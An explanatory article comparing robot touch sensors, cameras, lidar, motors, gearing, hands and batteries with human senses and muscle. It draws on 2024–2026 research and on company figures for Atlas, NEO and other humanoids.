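When a glass begins to slip, the RA1 fibres fire a burst even though the fingers are still squeezing just as hard. A reflex tightens the grip about 74 milliseconds after the slip starts, before the person notices anything. A deliberate reaction takes 150 milliseconds or more, and even the fastest correction based on sight takes about 100. In free fall, a glass drops 2.7 centimetres in 74 milliseconds and 11 centimetres in 150.

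People also grip objects a little harder than they need to. Zangrandi (2021), in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, explains that this safety margin gives the reflex time to work. The margin grows when people wear gloves or lose feeling in their fingertips.

### Experiments with numbed fingers

Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long to light it.

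Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, ran a larger experiment with 11 people. They numbed the thumb, index and middle fingers of one hand, then asked each person to move 6-millimetre-wide metal pegs into 6.5-millimetre holes and back. Everyone still managed the task but took significantly longer. Six of the participants also received injections of salt water, which did not have this effect.

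Numbness also changed where people looked. When the first five participants placed pegs, their eyes normally led their hands by 159 milliseconds. After the injection, the lead fell to 73 milliseconds because they watched their fingers instead of looking ahead, even when the hand was empty.

More severe loss of touch has larger effects. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which 7 out of 10 people with numbed fingerpads dropped an object, and a patient with a severe loss of touch who took about 14 minutes on a pegboard test, ten times as long as normal. Some of the difficulty in the short experiments may come from weakness. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* found that numbing some fingers reduced maximum grip force, even in fingers that still had feeling.

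Miall and colleagues studied three people whose muscles worked normally but who had lost all sense of touch and limb position in their arms and hands 15 to 40 years earlier. One of them rated only 2 of 18 everyday tasks as difficult, because he had found other ways to do them, mostly by watching his hands. The other two found at least the eight hardest tasks difficult or impossible.

These cases suggest that a robot without touch might still do a lot, though slowly and clumsily. But the people who managed without touch had human hands and used a human brain to work out what their fingers were doing.

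### How touch sensors work

In a resistive sensor, pressure squeezes a soft conducting material and lowers its electrical resistance. The sensor is thin and cheap, but its reading depends partly on earlier presses. A capacitive sensor has two conducting plates with a soft layer between them. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is inversely proportional to the gap between the plates, so it doubles when pressure halves the gap. Capacitive sensors respond to a light touch but also pick up electrical noise.

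A magnetic sensor has magnets or magnetic particles in soft rubber, above chips that measure magnetic fields. Pressing the rubber changes the field differently from dragging it sideways, so the sensor can measure both pressure and shear (sideways force). *Tactile Robotics* (2025) warns that outside magnetic fields can seriously disturb the readings.

Camera-based sensors such as GelSight, developed at MIT, give the finest detail. A small camera sits behind a soft gel, and lights inside the finger show how the gel deforms against an object. Software works out the object's shape from the shading, and the movement of markers in the gel shows shear.

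*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six sensors on real robots. The prices below come from that paper, and most of the other figures are typical values from Zhang and Deng.

| Type | Finest detail | Readings per second | Shear | Thickness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | millimetres | tens to 100 | no | thin | $5 to $35 |
| Capacitive | millimetres | about 100 | little | thin | not tested |
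| Magnetic | millimetres | hundreds | yes | thin | $35 |
| Camera and gel | hundredths to tenths of a millimetre | 30 to 120 | yes | bulky | $965 |
| Contact microphone | no position | 44,100 | no | thin | $27 |

Camera-based touch sensors can resolve finer detail than human skin, but they are slow. A sensor that takes 60 pictures a second can't follow vibrations faster than 30 a second, and the vibrations that signal a slip reach hundreds a second. A contact microphone can detect these vibrations but can't measure steady pressure.

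The material also takes time to respond. When Zorin and colleagues pressed each sensor with a motor, the $5 resistive sensor reached 90% of its full reading in 17 milliseconds and the magnetic one in 29. The camera-based sensor took 132 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the entire human grip reflex. A robot can start to react before the reading settles, so these times don't strictly limit how fast its reflexes can be.

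Soft gels also wear out. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) held two commercial camera-based sensors, GelSight Mini and DIGIT, against a rotating drum of sandpaper. The sensors' surfaces tore after 24 to 30 seconds. When a probe pressed them repeatedly with a force of 39 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kilograms, they tore after about 1,100 to 1,600 presses, which took 25 to 35 minutes.

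Cottrell and colleagues built a fingertip with a polyurethane film 0.085 millimetres thick over the gel. It lasted 2 to 3 hours on the sandpaper, and all nine copies still worked after at least 320,000 presses over 5 to 8 days. The worn part can't repair itself as skin does, but it snaps off for replacement. These tests exaggerate wear and don't predict how long a fingertip would last in a factory, but they suggest that ordinary materials can solve much of the problem.

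### Covering a whole hand

Most robot hands with touch sensors have them only on the pads of the fingertips. People also use the sides of their fingers to steer chopsticks and scissors, and the palm to hold a tool.

Suppose an engineer wants 1,000 sensing points on a hand and 1,000 readings a second from each. With one wire per point and a shared return wire, 1,001 wires would have to pass through the wrist. A grid needs far fewer. With 32 wires running one way and 32 the other, there are 1,024 crossings, each of which can be a sensing point, and only 64 wires. But if the electronics read one crossing at a time, they have

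1 second ÷ (1,024 points × 1,000 readings) ≈ 1 microsecond

for each reading. Reading all 32 points in a row at once raises this to 31 microseconds but takes more electronics. Current can also leak through neighbouring crossings and blur the reading, and one broken wire disables 32 points. Small chips in the skin could send their readings along a few shared wires, but they add stiff parts to a surface that has to bend.

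The amount of data is modest. At 2 bytes per reading, 1,000 points produce

1,000 points × 1,000 readings per second × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per second,

or 6 megabytes if each point measures force in three directions. Five camera-based fingertips, each sending 60 uncompressed colour pictures a second at 320 by 240 pixels, would produce 69 megabytes per second. *PP-Tac* (2025) notes that such video streams can limit the frame rate when a hand has many sensors.

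Processing touch readings takes little computing power. Moravec allowed 100 operations for each detection in the retina. At that rate, a million touch readings a second would need 100 million operations per second, and Tesla's AI4 car computer can do five million times as many. The difficulty with touch is therefore clearly in the physical sensor more than in the arithmetic.

Fingers also bend, so every grasp flexes the skin's wires and stretches the skin over the knuckles, which can produce a signal that looks like contact. Readings also drift over time. In a one-hour test by Zorin and colleagues, the resting value of one resistive sensor wandered, and the magnetic sensor's readings drifted steadily. According to Zhang and Deng, every new magnetic skin needs fresh calibration because the rubber changes as it ages.

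The F-TAC Hand, a laboratory device described in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), has touch sensors over 70% of its surface and resolves details of 0.1 millimetres. In 600 trials, it did significantly better than versions without touch. But makers of mass-produced humanoid hands mostly use resistive skins because they are cheap.

A robot with good skin still needs data to learn from. One touch sensor produces pictures, another a grid of pressures and a third a few forces, so researchers can't simply combine their recordings. Zhang and Deng suggest converting all the recordings into a map of the force at each point on the skin. This would give all robots a common format but would discard texture, vibration and temperature.

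Brooks thinks the problem is deeper. Engineers had developed ways to record and transmit speech and pictures for people long before machines learned to recognise them, and in doing so had worked out which parts of the signal mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back to someone else, and Brooks considers it "probably dumb" to try to teach machines dexterity without one.

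Some recent results count against the strongest version of this view. *SimpleTouch* (2026) describes a robot model that learned to use touch from only 50 demonstrations of each task. It used pretrained software to interpret what it sensed, but had not previously been trained to control a robot using touch. The model succeeded in 77.5% of attempts across six tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in which a general-purpose OpenAI model received pictures from touch sensors. On three of the tasks where touch helped, its success rate rose from 30% to 90%, from 60% to 100% and from 80% to 100%. In one task, the model used the change in shape of the sensor's gel to determine when to stop turning a key and pull it out. These tasks need much less dexterity than lighting a match, so Brooks could still be right about harder ones.

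### Force and limb position

People know where their limbs are without looking, thanks to sensors in the muscles, tendons and joints. Stretching of the skin also helps, according to *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*. Robots also sense the position of their limbs very well, using encoders that measure the angle of each joint, often to a hundredth of a degree or better. In an arm 70 centimetres long, an error of a hundredth of a degree at the shoulder moves the hand by only 0.12 millimetres. Bending in the arm and looseness in the gears usually add more error than that.

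Force is harder to measure. The cheapest method is to infer it from the current in the motors, since a motor's torque (turning force) is proportional to its current. Suppose a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and its gears multiply torque by 100. Each ampere then gives 10 newton-metres at the joint, minus the torque lost to friction in the gears. If friction varies unpredictably by 2 newton-metres, a robot with a forearm half a metre long can't detect a push of 4 newtons at the hand, which is about the weight of a full drink can and far more than it takes to crush a crisp.

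Zhang and Deng say that friction and motor inertia make it hard to estimate outside forces accurately from motor current in conventional industrial arms. Some newer arms have torque sensors in the joints, after the gears, which avoids most of the problem. Other robots have a force sensor at the wrist. But when two fingers squeeze an object from opposite sides, their forces cancel before they reach the wrist, so a wrist sensor can measure the object's weight but not how hard the hand is gripping it. Neither joint sensors nor wrist sensors can show which part of a finger is touching the object, so a robot that needs this information must have sensors in its skin.

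### Cameras and the eye

Cameras compare much better with the human eye. The eye can handle a brightness range of very roughly 10,000 to 1 within one scene, and a far wider range after it has adapted. Car cameras reach about 1,000,000 to 1 by combining long and short exposures, although fast movement can blur the result.

At the centre of gaze, a person with good sight can resolve about 60 pixels per degree. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view has only 32 pixels per degree, but the same camera has 128 with a lens that covers 30 degrees. Engineers can therefore match or exceed the eye's resolution by using several cameras with different lenses.

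Covering a view of 120 by 90 degrees at 60 pixels per degree would take 39 million pixels, but only about a million nerve fibres leave each eye. The eye can manage with so few because people see sharply only in a small central area and move their eyes to point it at what matters. As Brooks points out, image-recognition networks don't need these movements because they process the whole picture at high resolution, which takes more computing.

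A camera that takes 30 to 60 pictures a second delivers a new one every 17 to 33 milliseconds, while a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to correct a movement by sight. But slow software can cancel this advantage. Zhang and Deng report that large robot models take 50 to 300 milliseconds to process one set of pictures. Many then carry out half a second to two seconds of planned movement, and can't react to anything new while they do. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 9 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a driving computer has to be faster.

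### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo's also carry lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance to within a few centimetres. A pulse that hits a car 60 metres away returns after 400 billionths of a second. Radar uses radio waves in the same way, works better than lidar in fog, and measures speed directly from the change in the waves' frequency.

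A computer has to work out distance from camera pictures. With two cameras side by side, it can find the same object in both pictures and measure how far it has shifted:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels.

If the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the two cameras are 30 centimetres apart, an object 60 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images, and a half-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 3 metres. At 120 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by about 12 metres. Lidar stays accurate to a few centimetres at both distances.

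Lidar also saves computation, but this matters much less than it used to. Suppose a computer tests 100 possible shifts for each of a million pixels, at 10 operations per test, 30 times a second. This takes 3e10 operations per second. Moravec's PDP-10 would have needed more than eight hours to process each second of video, but Tesla's AI4 could keep up with the video using less than a ten-thousandth of its capacity.

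Tesla mostly relies on a neural network that has learned to judge distance from size, perspective and movement. This takes more computing than matching two pictures, much of it during training. Lidar can reduce the need for such training because it measures the distance even to objects that the software has never encountered and can't identify. A network trained on examples may misjudge the distance to an overturned lorry or a plain white wall.

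Elon Musk's main argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. This shows that eyes are enough when a human brain interprets what they see, but not that cameras are enough with a Tesla's computer. Anyone who thinks driving takes far less computing than a brain has can still accept the argument, but they should then expect better sensors to make driving easier. Musk also argues that extra sensors can disagree with the cameras, so the software has to choose which to use. That is a drawback, though a disagreement can also reveal that one of them is wrong.

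Price used to be a stronger objection to lidar. The lidars on early self-driving cars cost up to about $75,000 each, while some carmakers now buy units for a few hundred dollars. Waymo's strong safety record shows that a company can build a driverless service sooner by paying for more sensors. It does not settle the dispute, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their maps, software and use of remote helpers.

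### How much touch helps robots

Software can replace some touch sensing as well. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot model that trained with touch data but then worked from cameras alone. On real robots it succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained without touch data, apparently because it had learned to recognize contact visually.

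Vision can't replace touch when pictures don't show the difference between objects. Zorin and colleagues had robots lift identical cans, some empty and some full of marbles. Robots without touch tended to close the gripper to the same average width for both, while those with touch learned to grip the heavy cans differently.

The clearest comparison is in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026), a Toyota Research Institute study that ran 1,000 trials on one robot arm, using the same demonstrations with and without touch. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5, a large robot model that works from camera pictures, with a version that also uses touch, and the results were much less encouraging.

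| Task | Tested by | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a marker in an opaque bag | Yang and colleagues | 22% | 82% |
| Same task, with a camera on the wrist | Yang and colleagues | 50% | 72% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | Yang and colleagues | 22% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | Yang and colleagues | 15% | 47% |
| Place a rigid block, with a wrist camera | Yang and colleagues | 60% | 60% |
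| Thread a nut onto a screw | Xiang and colleagues | 47% | 47% |
| Plug in a charger | Xiang and colleagues | 20% | 13% |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | Xiang and colleagues | 57% | 10% |

Touch helped Yang and colleagues' robot most when its cameras could not see the contact. The robot was significantly better at finding the marker and wiping the board when it had touch but no wrist camera than when it had a wrist camera but no touch. But they used only one kind of robot, and they trained each model only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

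Touch made the model worse at using the Allen key. The key often slipped a little in the gripper, and the model treated the slip as a sign that the screw was tight and stopped too early. When threading the nut, the model succeeded equally often with and without touch, but it pressed with more than 40 newtons in 83% of attempts with touch, compared with 27% without. Some collisions involved the back of the finger, which had no sensor. In other cases the sensor registered the contact, but the model had not learned to respond as the human demonstrators did, for example by feeling for the holes of a socket.

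An expensive sensor doesn't guarantee success either. In Zorin and colleagues' tests, the $965 camera-based sensor lowered the success rate for lifting cans from 95% to 80%, though with 20 attempts each this could be chance. The $27 microphone raised the success rate for inserting a plug from 2 in 10 to 7 in 10, matching the best result from any sensor. The fingertip material also mattered. Without touch data, robots with soft, grippy pads moved the cans successfully 81% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with slippery pads.

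More training data can help more than adding touch. *ViTacWorld* (2026) reports that extra practice data raised the average success rate of a model with touch by 36.5 percentage points. The same model without touch gained 34.5 points from matching data, but the version with touch stayed ahead on every task.

Xiang and colleagues found that touch can also help a robot adapt to a change it can't see. They trained four models on a door whose knob had to turn 60 degrees, then tested them on identical-looking doors that needed 72 or 80. One model with touch turned the knob further, opening the 72-degree door 80% of the time and the 80-degree door 53% of the time. The success rates of the other three, including another with touch, fell by about half on the 72-degree door and almost to zero on the 80-degree one. With a knob 5 millimetres narrower, all four models failed every attempt because they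 closed the gripper only as far as they had for the original knob.

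## Actuators: motors, gears and hands compared with muscle

A robot that feels a glass slipping will still drop it if its fingers tighten too slowly, and may break it if they squeeze too hard. Its limbs have to produce enough force, move fast, give way when they hit something, survive knocks and waste little energy. Engineers can meet any one of these requirements with ordinary parts, but it is difficult to meet them all at once because most ways of making an arm stronger also make it heavier, stiffer or slower.

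### Muscle and the alternatives

Muscle pulls with about 30 newtons per square centimetre of cross-section. The biceps attaches about 4 centimetres from the elbow, while the hand is about 35 centimetres away. Holding a 5-kilogram weight with the forearm level therefore takes

5 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.35 m = 17 newton-metres

of torque at the elbow, and the biceps has to pull with about 430 newtons, nearly nine times the weight. In return, the hand moves nearly nine times as fast as the muscle shortens.

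An electric motor spins at thousands of turns a minute but produces little torque, so engineers add gears that trade speed for torque. Hydraulic limbs use a pump to push oil into cylinders. Artificial muscles are materials or pouches that contract when heated or electrified. The figures below are typical, and individual designs can fall well outside them.

| Actuator | Pull per square centimetre | Power per kilogram | Efficiency | Time to respond | Lifetime |
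|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 20–35 N | 50 W sustained, up to 300 W briefly | 20–25% of the energy in food | 50–100 milliseconds | decades, with repair |
| Electric motor with gears | depends on the gears | 100–500 W | 60–85% when moving, zero when holding still | a few milliseconds | around 10,000 hours |
| Hydraulic cylinder | about 2,000 N | over 1,000 W, without the pump | 10–50% for the whole system | about 10 milliseconds | millions of strokes, with leaks |
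| Shape-memory wire (contracts when heated) | up to 20,000 N | over 1,000 W in bursts | under 5% | up to seconds, because it must cool | thousands to millions of cycles |
| Oil-filled pouch squeezed by high voltage | up to 30 N | 100–600 W at peak | about 20% | tens of milliseconds | about a million cycles in laboratories |

Muscle is clearly best only in the lifetime column. An engineer who needed just force, power or speed would choose something else. But each alternative has a serious weakness. Shape-memory wire wastes nearly all its energy as heat, and the pouches need thousands of volts. Ma (2025), in a review of soft robot hands, reports that newer artificial muscles have high energy density and run quietly, and that some can repair themselves. Few of these newer muscles have been used outside the laboratory.

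Nearly all humanoid robots now use electric motors, so the main mechanical question is how to gear them. Hydraulics once seemed the obvious choice for strong robots, and the American robot maker Boston Dynamics used them in its humanoid Atlas for years. In 2024 it replaced that machine with an electric one that was stronger and had a wider range of movement, according to Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed*. Hydraulic robots have to carry a pump, valves and hoses, and the valves waste energy whenever they restrict the flow of oil.

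### How gears multiply inertia

Gears of ratio N make the motor turn N times for each turn of the joint and multiply its torque by N. They also make the motor much harder to move from outside. Moment of inertia measures how strongly an object resists changes in its rotation. To give the joint an angular acceleration α, someone pushing on the arm has to give the motor's spinning part, the rotor, an acceleration of N × α. A rotor with inertia J needs a torque of J × N × α for that, and the gears multiply this by N again at the joint. The arm therefore behaves as if it had an extra inertia of

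J × N².

A small motor rotor with an inertia of 2e-5 kg·m² feels like 0.2 kg·m² through 100:1 gears and about 0.0007 through 6:1 gears. A person's forearm and hand have an inertia of about 0.07 kg·m² around the elbow. In a robot forearm with the same inertia, the rotor, which might weigh less than 100 grams, would add about three times the forearm's own inertia through the 100:1 gears, but only 1% through the 6:1 gears. Anyone hit by the hand, 35 centimetres from the elbow, would feel a mass of about 2.2 kilograms in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

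Friction makes the arm even stiffer. If the motor has 0.02 newton-metres of friction, 100:1 gears turn it into 2 newton-metres at the joint, and the arm won't move until someone pushes on the hand with almost 6 newtons. With 6:1 gears, a push of about a third of a newton is enough. Engineers call a joint that yields to such a light push backdrivable.

*Motor Physics* (2024), by an engineer at 1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, uses a simple example to explain why many industrial arms work inside cages. A 3-kilogram wheel turning at 5 radians per second, a little under one turn per second, hits a fixed block and releases 3 joules. The wheel is then replaced by two of half the weight. One hits the block at the same speed as before, and the other drives it through gears. With 10:1 gearing, the driving wheel spins 10 times as fast, and the collision releases about 150 joules. At 100:1,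 it releases 15,000, as much energy as a baseball has at 1,000 miles an hour.

The physics is right, but the example greatly exaggerates the danger because its second wheel is 80 centimetres across and has 6,000 times the inertia of the small rotor above. At the same joint speed, the small rotor stores 2.5 joules behind 100:1 gears and the forearm stores 0.9, so gearing makes a blow about four times as energetic. That is a good reason to slow an arm down near people, but the blow won't destroy what it hits. Large factory arms are dangerous partly because they are heavy and their motors keep pushing after contact.

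The usual comparison also makes low gear ratios look better than they are, because it keeps the motor the same. With 6:1 gears, the small motor gives the joint only a seventeenth of the torque it would give with the higher ratio. To make up the difference, the motor would need about 17 times the current, because its torque is proportional to current. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so the windings would produce nearly 280 times as much heat and burn out.

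Designers use a wider motor instead. For a thin ring-shaped motor of fixed length, torque grows with the square of the radius and inertia with the cube. Seventeen times the torque takes about four times the radius and 68 times the inertia, or 0.0014 kg·m². Through 6:1 gears this feels like 0.05 kg·m² at the joint, which is a quarter of the 0.2 felt through 100:1 gears and less than the inertia of the forearm. So for an arm of equal strength, the felt inertia falls by a factor of about four, rather than the 280 that the lower gear ratio alone would give, and the motor is about four times as heavy.

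That trade-off can still be worthwhile in a leg, which has room for a wide motor close to the body. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* attributes much of the recent progress in walking robots to low-ratio drives, which MIT pioneered in its small four-legged robot Mini Cheetah.

### What a spring gains and loses

A spring between the gears and the joint also softens a blow. Suppose the forearm hits a wall and stops dead while the rotor behind it is still turning. The rotor winds up the spring until all its energy has gone into it. A rotor with felt inertia J, moving at speed ω as measured at the joint, carries ½Jω² of energy, and a spring of stiffness k holds τ²/2k at torque τ. Setting the two equal gives the peak torque on the gears:

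τ = ω × √(k × J).

The same spring limits how fast the motor can change the force at the joint. Above a frequency of about

f = √(k ÷ J) ÷ 2π,

the motor mostly winds the spring back and forth. Both formulas contain the square root of k, so a spring a quarter as stiff halves the peak torque but also halves the speed of response. Even without an added spring, steel gears bend slightly and act as a very stiff one. For a joint moving at 5 radians per second, and ignoring friction, the results are:

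| Drive | Felt inertia (kg·m²) | Stiffness (N·m per radian) | Peak torque (N·m) | Fastest response (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1, no added spring | 0.2 | 10,000 | 220 | 36 |
| 100:1, stiff spring | 0.2 | 2,000 | 100 | 16 |
| 100:1, soft spring | 0.2 | 500 | 50 | 8 |
| 6:1, wide motor, soft spring | 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 16 |

In the first row, a collision at moderate speed puts 13 times as much torque on the gears as holding a 5-kilogram weight does, which is why stiff, highly geared joints break. The last row shows the advantage of low felt inertia, which improves both speed and protection, whereas a softer spring improves protection but reduces speed.

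Researchers at MIT put such a spring inside one of the gears of a robot finger, where it takes almost no room. Bild explains in *The Future of Robotics Is in Good Hands* that a stiffer drive would respond faster but need stronger, and therefore bulkier, gears to survive impacts. The finger is a compromise for everyday work such as putting away dishes, and may not match a human finger's most extreme abilities.

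Software can imitate a spring by detecting a push and making the motor give way. This works well for slow contact. In a sudden collision, the rotor's inertia loads the gears before the motor can react, and friction prevents the software from detecting the lightest touches.

Muscle has a great advantage here because it has no fast-spinning parts. A relaxed arm gives way at once, and a person can stiffen it by tensing the muscles on both sides of a joint. *Motor Physics* points out that a robot that learns from videos of people may copy their joint angles exactly and still hit things much harder at the same speed, because of the inertia of its motors. It may have to work more slowly than the person in the video even if its software has captured the movement perfectly.

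### Fitting motors into a hand

A human hand has about 22 degrees of freedom, nearly as many as some humanoid robots have in the rest of their bodies. The muscles that power a strong grip are mostly in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons. A robot maker can copy this arrangement or put the motors in the hand.

A motor's torque falls faster than its mass as it shrinks. With the same current density in its windings, a motor half as long and half as wide has an eighth of the mass but only a sixteenth of the torque, because the magnetic force falls in proportion to volume and acts at half the radius. Small motors cool somewhat better and can take a denser current, but this recovers only part of the loss. A motor small enough for a finger therefore needs a high gear ratio, which brings back the friction and felt inertia that matter so much in fingers because they constantly bump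 into things.

Wuji and Sharpa, two leading hand makers, accept this. They build ever smaller motors into the joints and use software to make the fingers yield. Sharpa's Wave hand has 22 powered degrees of freedom and costs over $50,000.

Tesla put the motors in the forearm for the hand it showed in 2024, which has 22 degrees of freedom. Musk has said the hand and forearm account for most of the engineering difficulty of the Optimus robot's body. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Each hand has 22 powered degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. The gear ratios are 5:1 to 15:1, low enough for the motors to sense a push on a finger. 1X says ratios of 100:1 or 200:1 are common in robot hands. The fingertips press with up to 45 newtons, and the hand can be washed under a tap.

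Tendons have their own problems. They can pull but not push, so each joint needs a second tendon or a return spring. NASA's Robonaut 2, an older humanoid built for the International Space Station, used 16 motors for the 12 degrees of freedom in its fingers and thumb, and its forearm was 127 millimetres thick to make room for them. Tendons also lose force wherever they bend. If the friction coefficient is μ and the tendon turns through a total angle θ, the fraction of the pull that reaches the finger is

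e^(−μθ).

If the friction coefficient is 0.1 and a tendon bends through half a turn in total, friction takes away 27% of the pull, and this loss changes whenever the wrist bends. The tendons also stretch and wear. Bild calls the forearm design complex, expensive and prone to breaking, but 1X disputes this, citing its own test results.

Heat limits robot hands whether the motors are in the fingers or the forearm. A motor holding an object in place does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it draws turns into heat. A motor in the forearm has more room to cool than one in a finger, which has little metal around it to carry the heat away. Honda's hand, which has 16 powered joints, can press with 50 newtons at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds, according to Honda's *MULTI-FINGERED HAND*. Heat is the most likely reason for the time limit. Muscles have less endurance, since a person can keep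 up a maximal pinch for only a few seconds. Making a robot hand strong is less of a problem than making that strength fit in a small, light and durable form.

### Boston Dynamics' four fingers

Boston Dynamics makes its robots for factories and has deliberately avoided copying the human hand. Karl Price, a mechanical engineer there, explains that an Atlas hand has to lift heavy parts and survive being banged on a table or fallen on. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists the robot at 90 kilograms. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by a metre releases about 880 joules, and a hand that lands first has to withstand part of that energy.

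The company's earlier gripper had two fingers and a thumb that could rotate to face either finger. heise online's *Three-finger gripper* reports that it had seven motors: two for each finger, two for the thumb and one more to rotate the thumb. Each added finger raises the cost of a hand considerably, and the company found that two fingers and a thumb could grip almost anything its engineers tried.

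The hand that followed in October 2026 has a thumb with four degrees of freedom and three fingers with three each, for a total of 13. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that this design lets Atlas turn an object within its hand, catch it again when it slips, and hold a drill while pressing the trigger. To decide whether to add a little finger, employees taped their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. They concluded that a fifth finger wasn't worth three more actuators.

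That experiment is a clever way to find out what a finger is for, but people whose fingers were taped for a day still had all the other advantages of a human hand. It also concerned the sort of work Boston Dynamics has in mind. But Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that Figure and other companies that want to put robots in homes think the robots' hands need more than three fingers.

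The hand's 13 actuators are identical sealed units inside the joints, with no cables running through them to fray, according to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. A technician can replace each actuator as a whole unit. The hand can bear more than 45 kilograms, even though the engineers slightly reduced its grip force to make it easier to control. It is a little larger than a human hand, which gives the motors more room.

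The more actuators a hand has, the more likely it is that one will fail. If each actuator has a 99% chance of lasting a year, and failures are independent, a pair of hands with 13 actuators each has a 77% chance of getting through the year without a breakdown. With 22 in each hand, the chance falls to 64%. To make the more complex pair as reliable as the simpler one, its maker would need to cut the failure rate of each actuator by about two fifths.

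Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on Atlas's behaviour, told IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" and that many designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes the article, which concludes that packing everything into the size of a human hand makes the hand fragile or expensive, and probably both. The article says such hands are good only for research and demonstrations for now.

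1X had made hundreds of its hands with 25 degrees of freedom by July 2026 and said its production line could make 10,000 that year. This weakens the claim that nobody can manufacture such hands, but it doesn't show how long they last in use. Boston Dynamics and 1X both have products to sell, so independent side-by-side tests of their hands would be far more useful than either company's account.

### How long hands last

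The founders of Kyber Labs, a start-up that makes robot hands, told Koetsier that "literally zero" robot hands were doing routine work and that the best ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and break constantly. Their company could benefit from these claims, and simple grippers have done routine factory work for decades. But they are right that durability gets much less attention than dexterity.

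Some makers now publish test results. Suppose a hand closes once every five seconds during an eight-hour shift, or 5,760 times a day. The published figures then translate into working days:

| Part and test | Cycles | Equivalent working days |
|---|---|---|
| Honda hand, mixed loads on the fingertips | 450,000 | 78 |
| Honda hand, lifting 5 kilograms (part of the same total) | 24,000 | 4 |
| NEO wrist, high load | over 2,000,000 | over 347 |
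| NEO tendon drive, normal load | 2,000,000 | 347 |
| NEO tendon drive, three times normal load | 100,000 | 17 |

The two ratings for NEO's tendon drive come from a specification sheet published by iFixit. By these ratings, tripling the load cuts the drive's life by a factor of 20. Bearings behave similarly, with a life that falls roughly with the cube of the load. A hand that may last for years if it mostly folds towels could wear out in weeks if it carries heavy pans.

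These are the makers' own figures, and most give how long a part ran without failing, so Honda's hand may last much longer than 78 working days. But a test rig repeats clean, planned movements, while a robot in a home has to withstand grit, hot water, slammed drawers and falls. Humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* sensibly treats the wrist's two million cycles as more important for a home robot than any demonstration of dexterity. Even so, 347 working days is about 16 months of five-day weeks, and a buyer will probably want the robot to last longer. 1X plans for this by making worn tendon drives replaceable within a day.

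Human hands last for decades largely because skin, muscle and bone repair themselves and reflexes pull the hand away from damage. Robots' closest equivalent to self-repair is replaceable parts. If a module is cheap and takes five minutes to change, a robot hand that breaks twice a year could be acceptable in a factory with a technician, but it would be much more of a nuisance in a private home.

### Batteries

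NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts about four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day averages about 120 watts, including sleep. The robot uses power at a rate not far from a person's but carries much less energy. A kilogram of body fat holds about 10 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 0.2 in a kilogram of lithium-ion battery. Motors turn a larger share of their energy into movement than muscles do, but fat still provides about 15 times as much useful work per kilogram.

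This matters less than it seems to, because robots can recharge quickly. NEO needs six minutes of fast charging for each hour of operation, so it could work for ten hours out of every eleven. Atlas also runs for about four hours, and The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that it can swap its own batteries in under three minutes, so it would lose only about 1% of its working time. Battery life is an obstacle for robots that must work far from a socket, such as on a farm or in a collapsed building, but hardly for those in a warehouse.

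A robot's computer takes a noticeable share of its battery power. Nvidia's robot version of its Thor chip draws between 40 and 130 watts, or 19% to 62% of NEO's average power draw. The brain uses 20 watts, around a fifth of what a resting person needs. A robot that did much more computing on board would need a bigger battery or run for less time. It could send the hardest problems to a data centre by radio as long as the answer could wait, but the reflex that stops a glass from slipping can't wait, so it has to run on board.

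### What the parts cost

Published estimates often put actuators at around half the cost of a humanoid's parts, several times the computer's share. Three kinds of part account for much of the actuators' cost.

- **Gearboxes.** Many robot joints use a strain-wave gear, in which a thin steel ring with, say, 200 teeth flexes inside a rigid ring with 202. Each turn of the motor moves the joint by only two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100:1 in a very small space. The thin ring has to bend millions of times without cracking.
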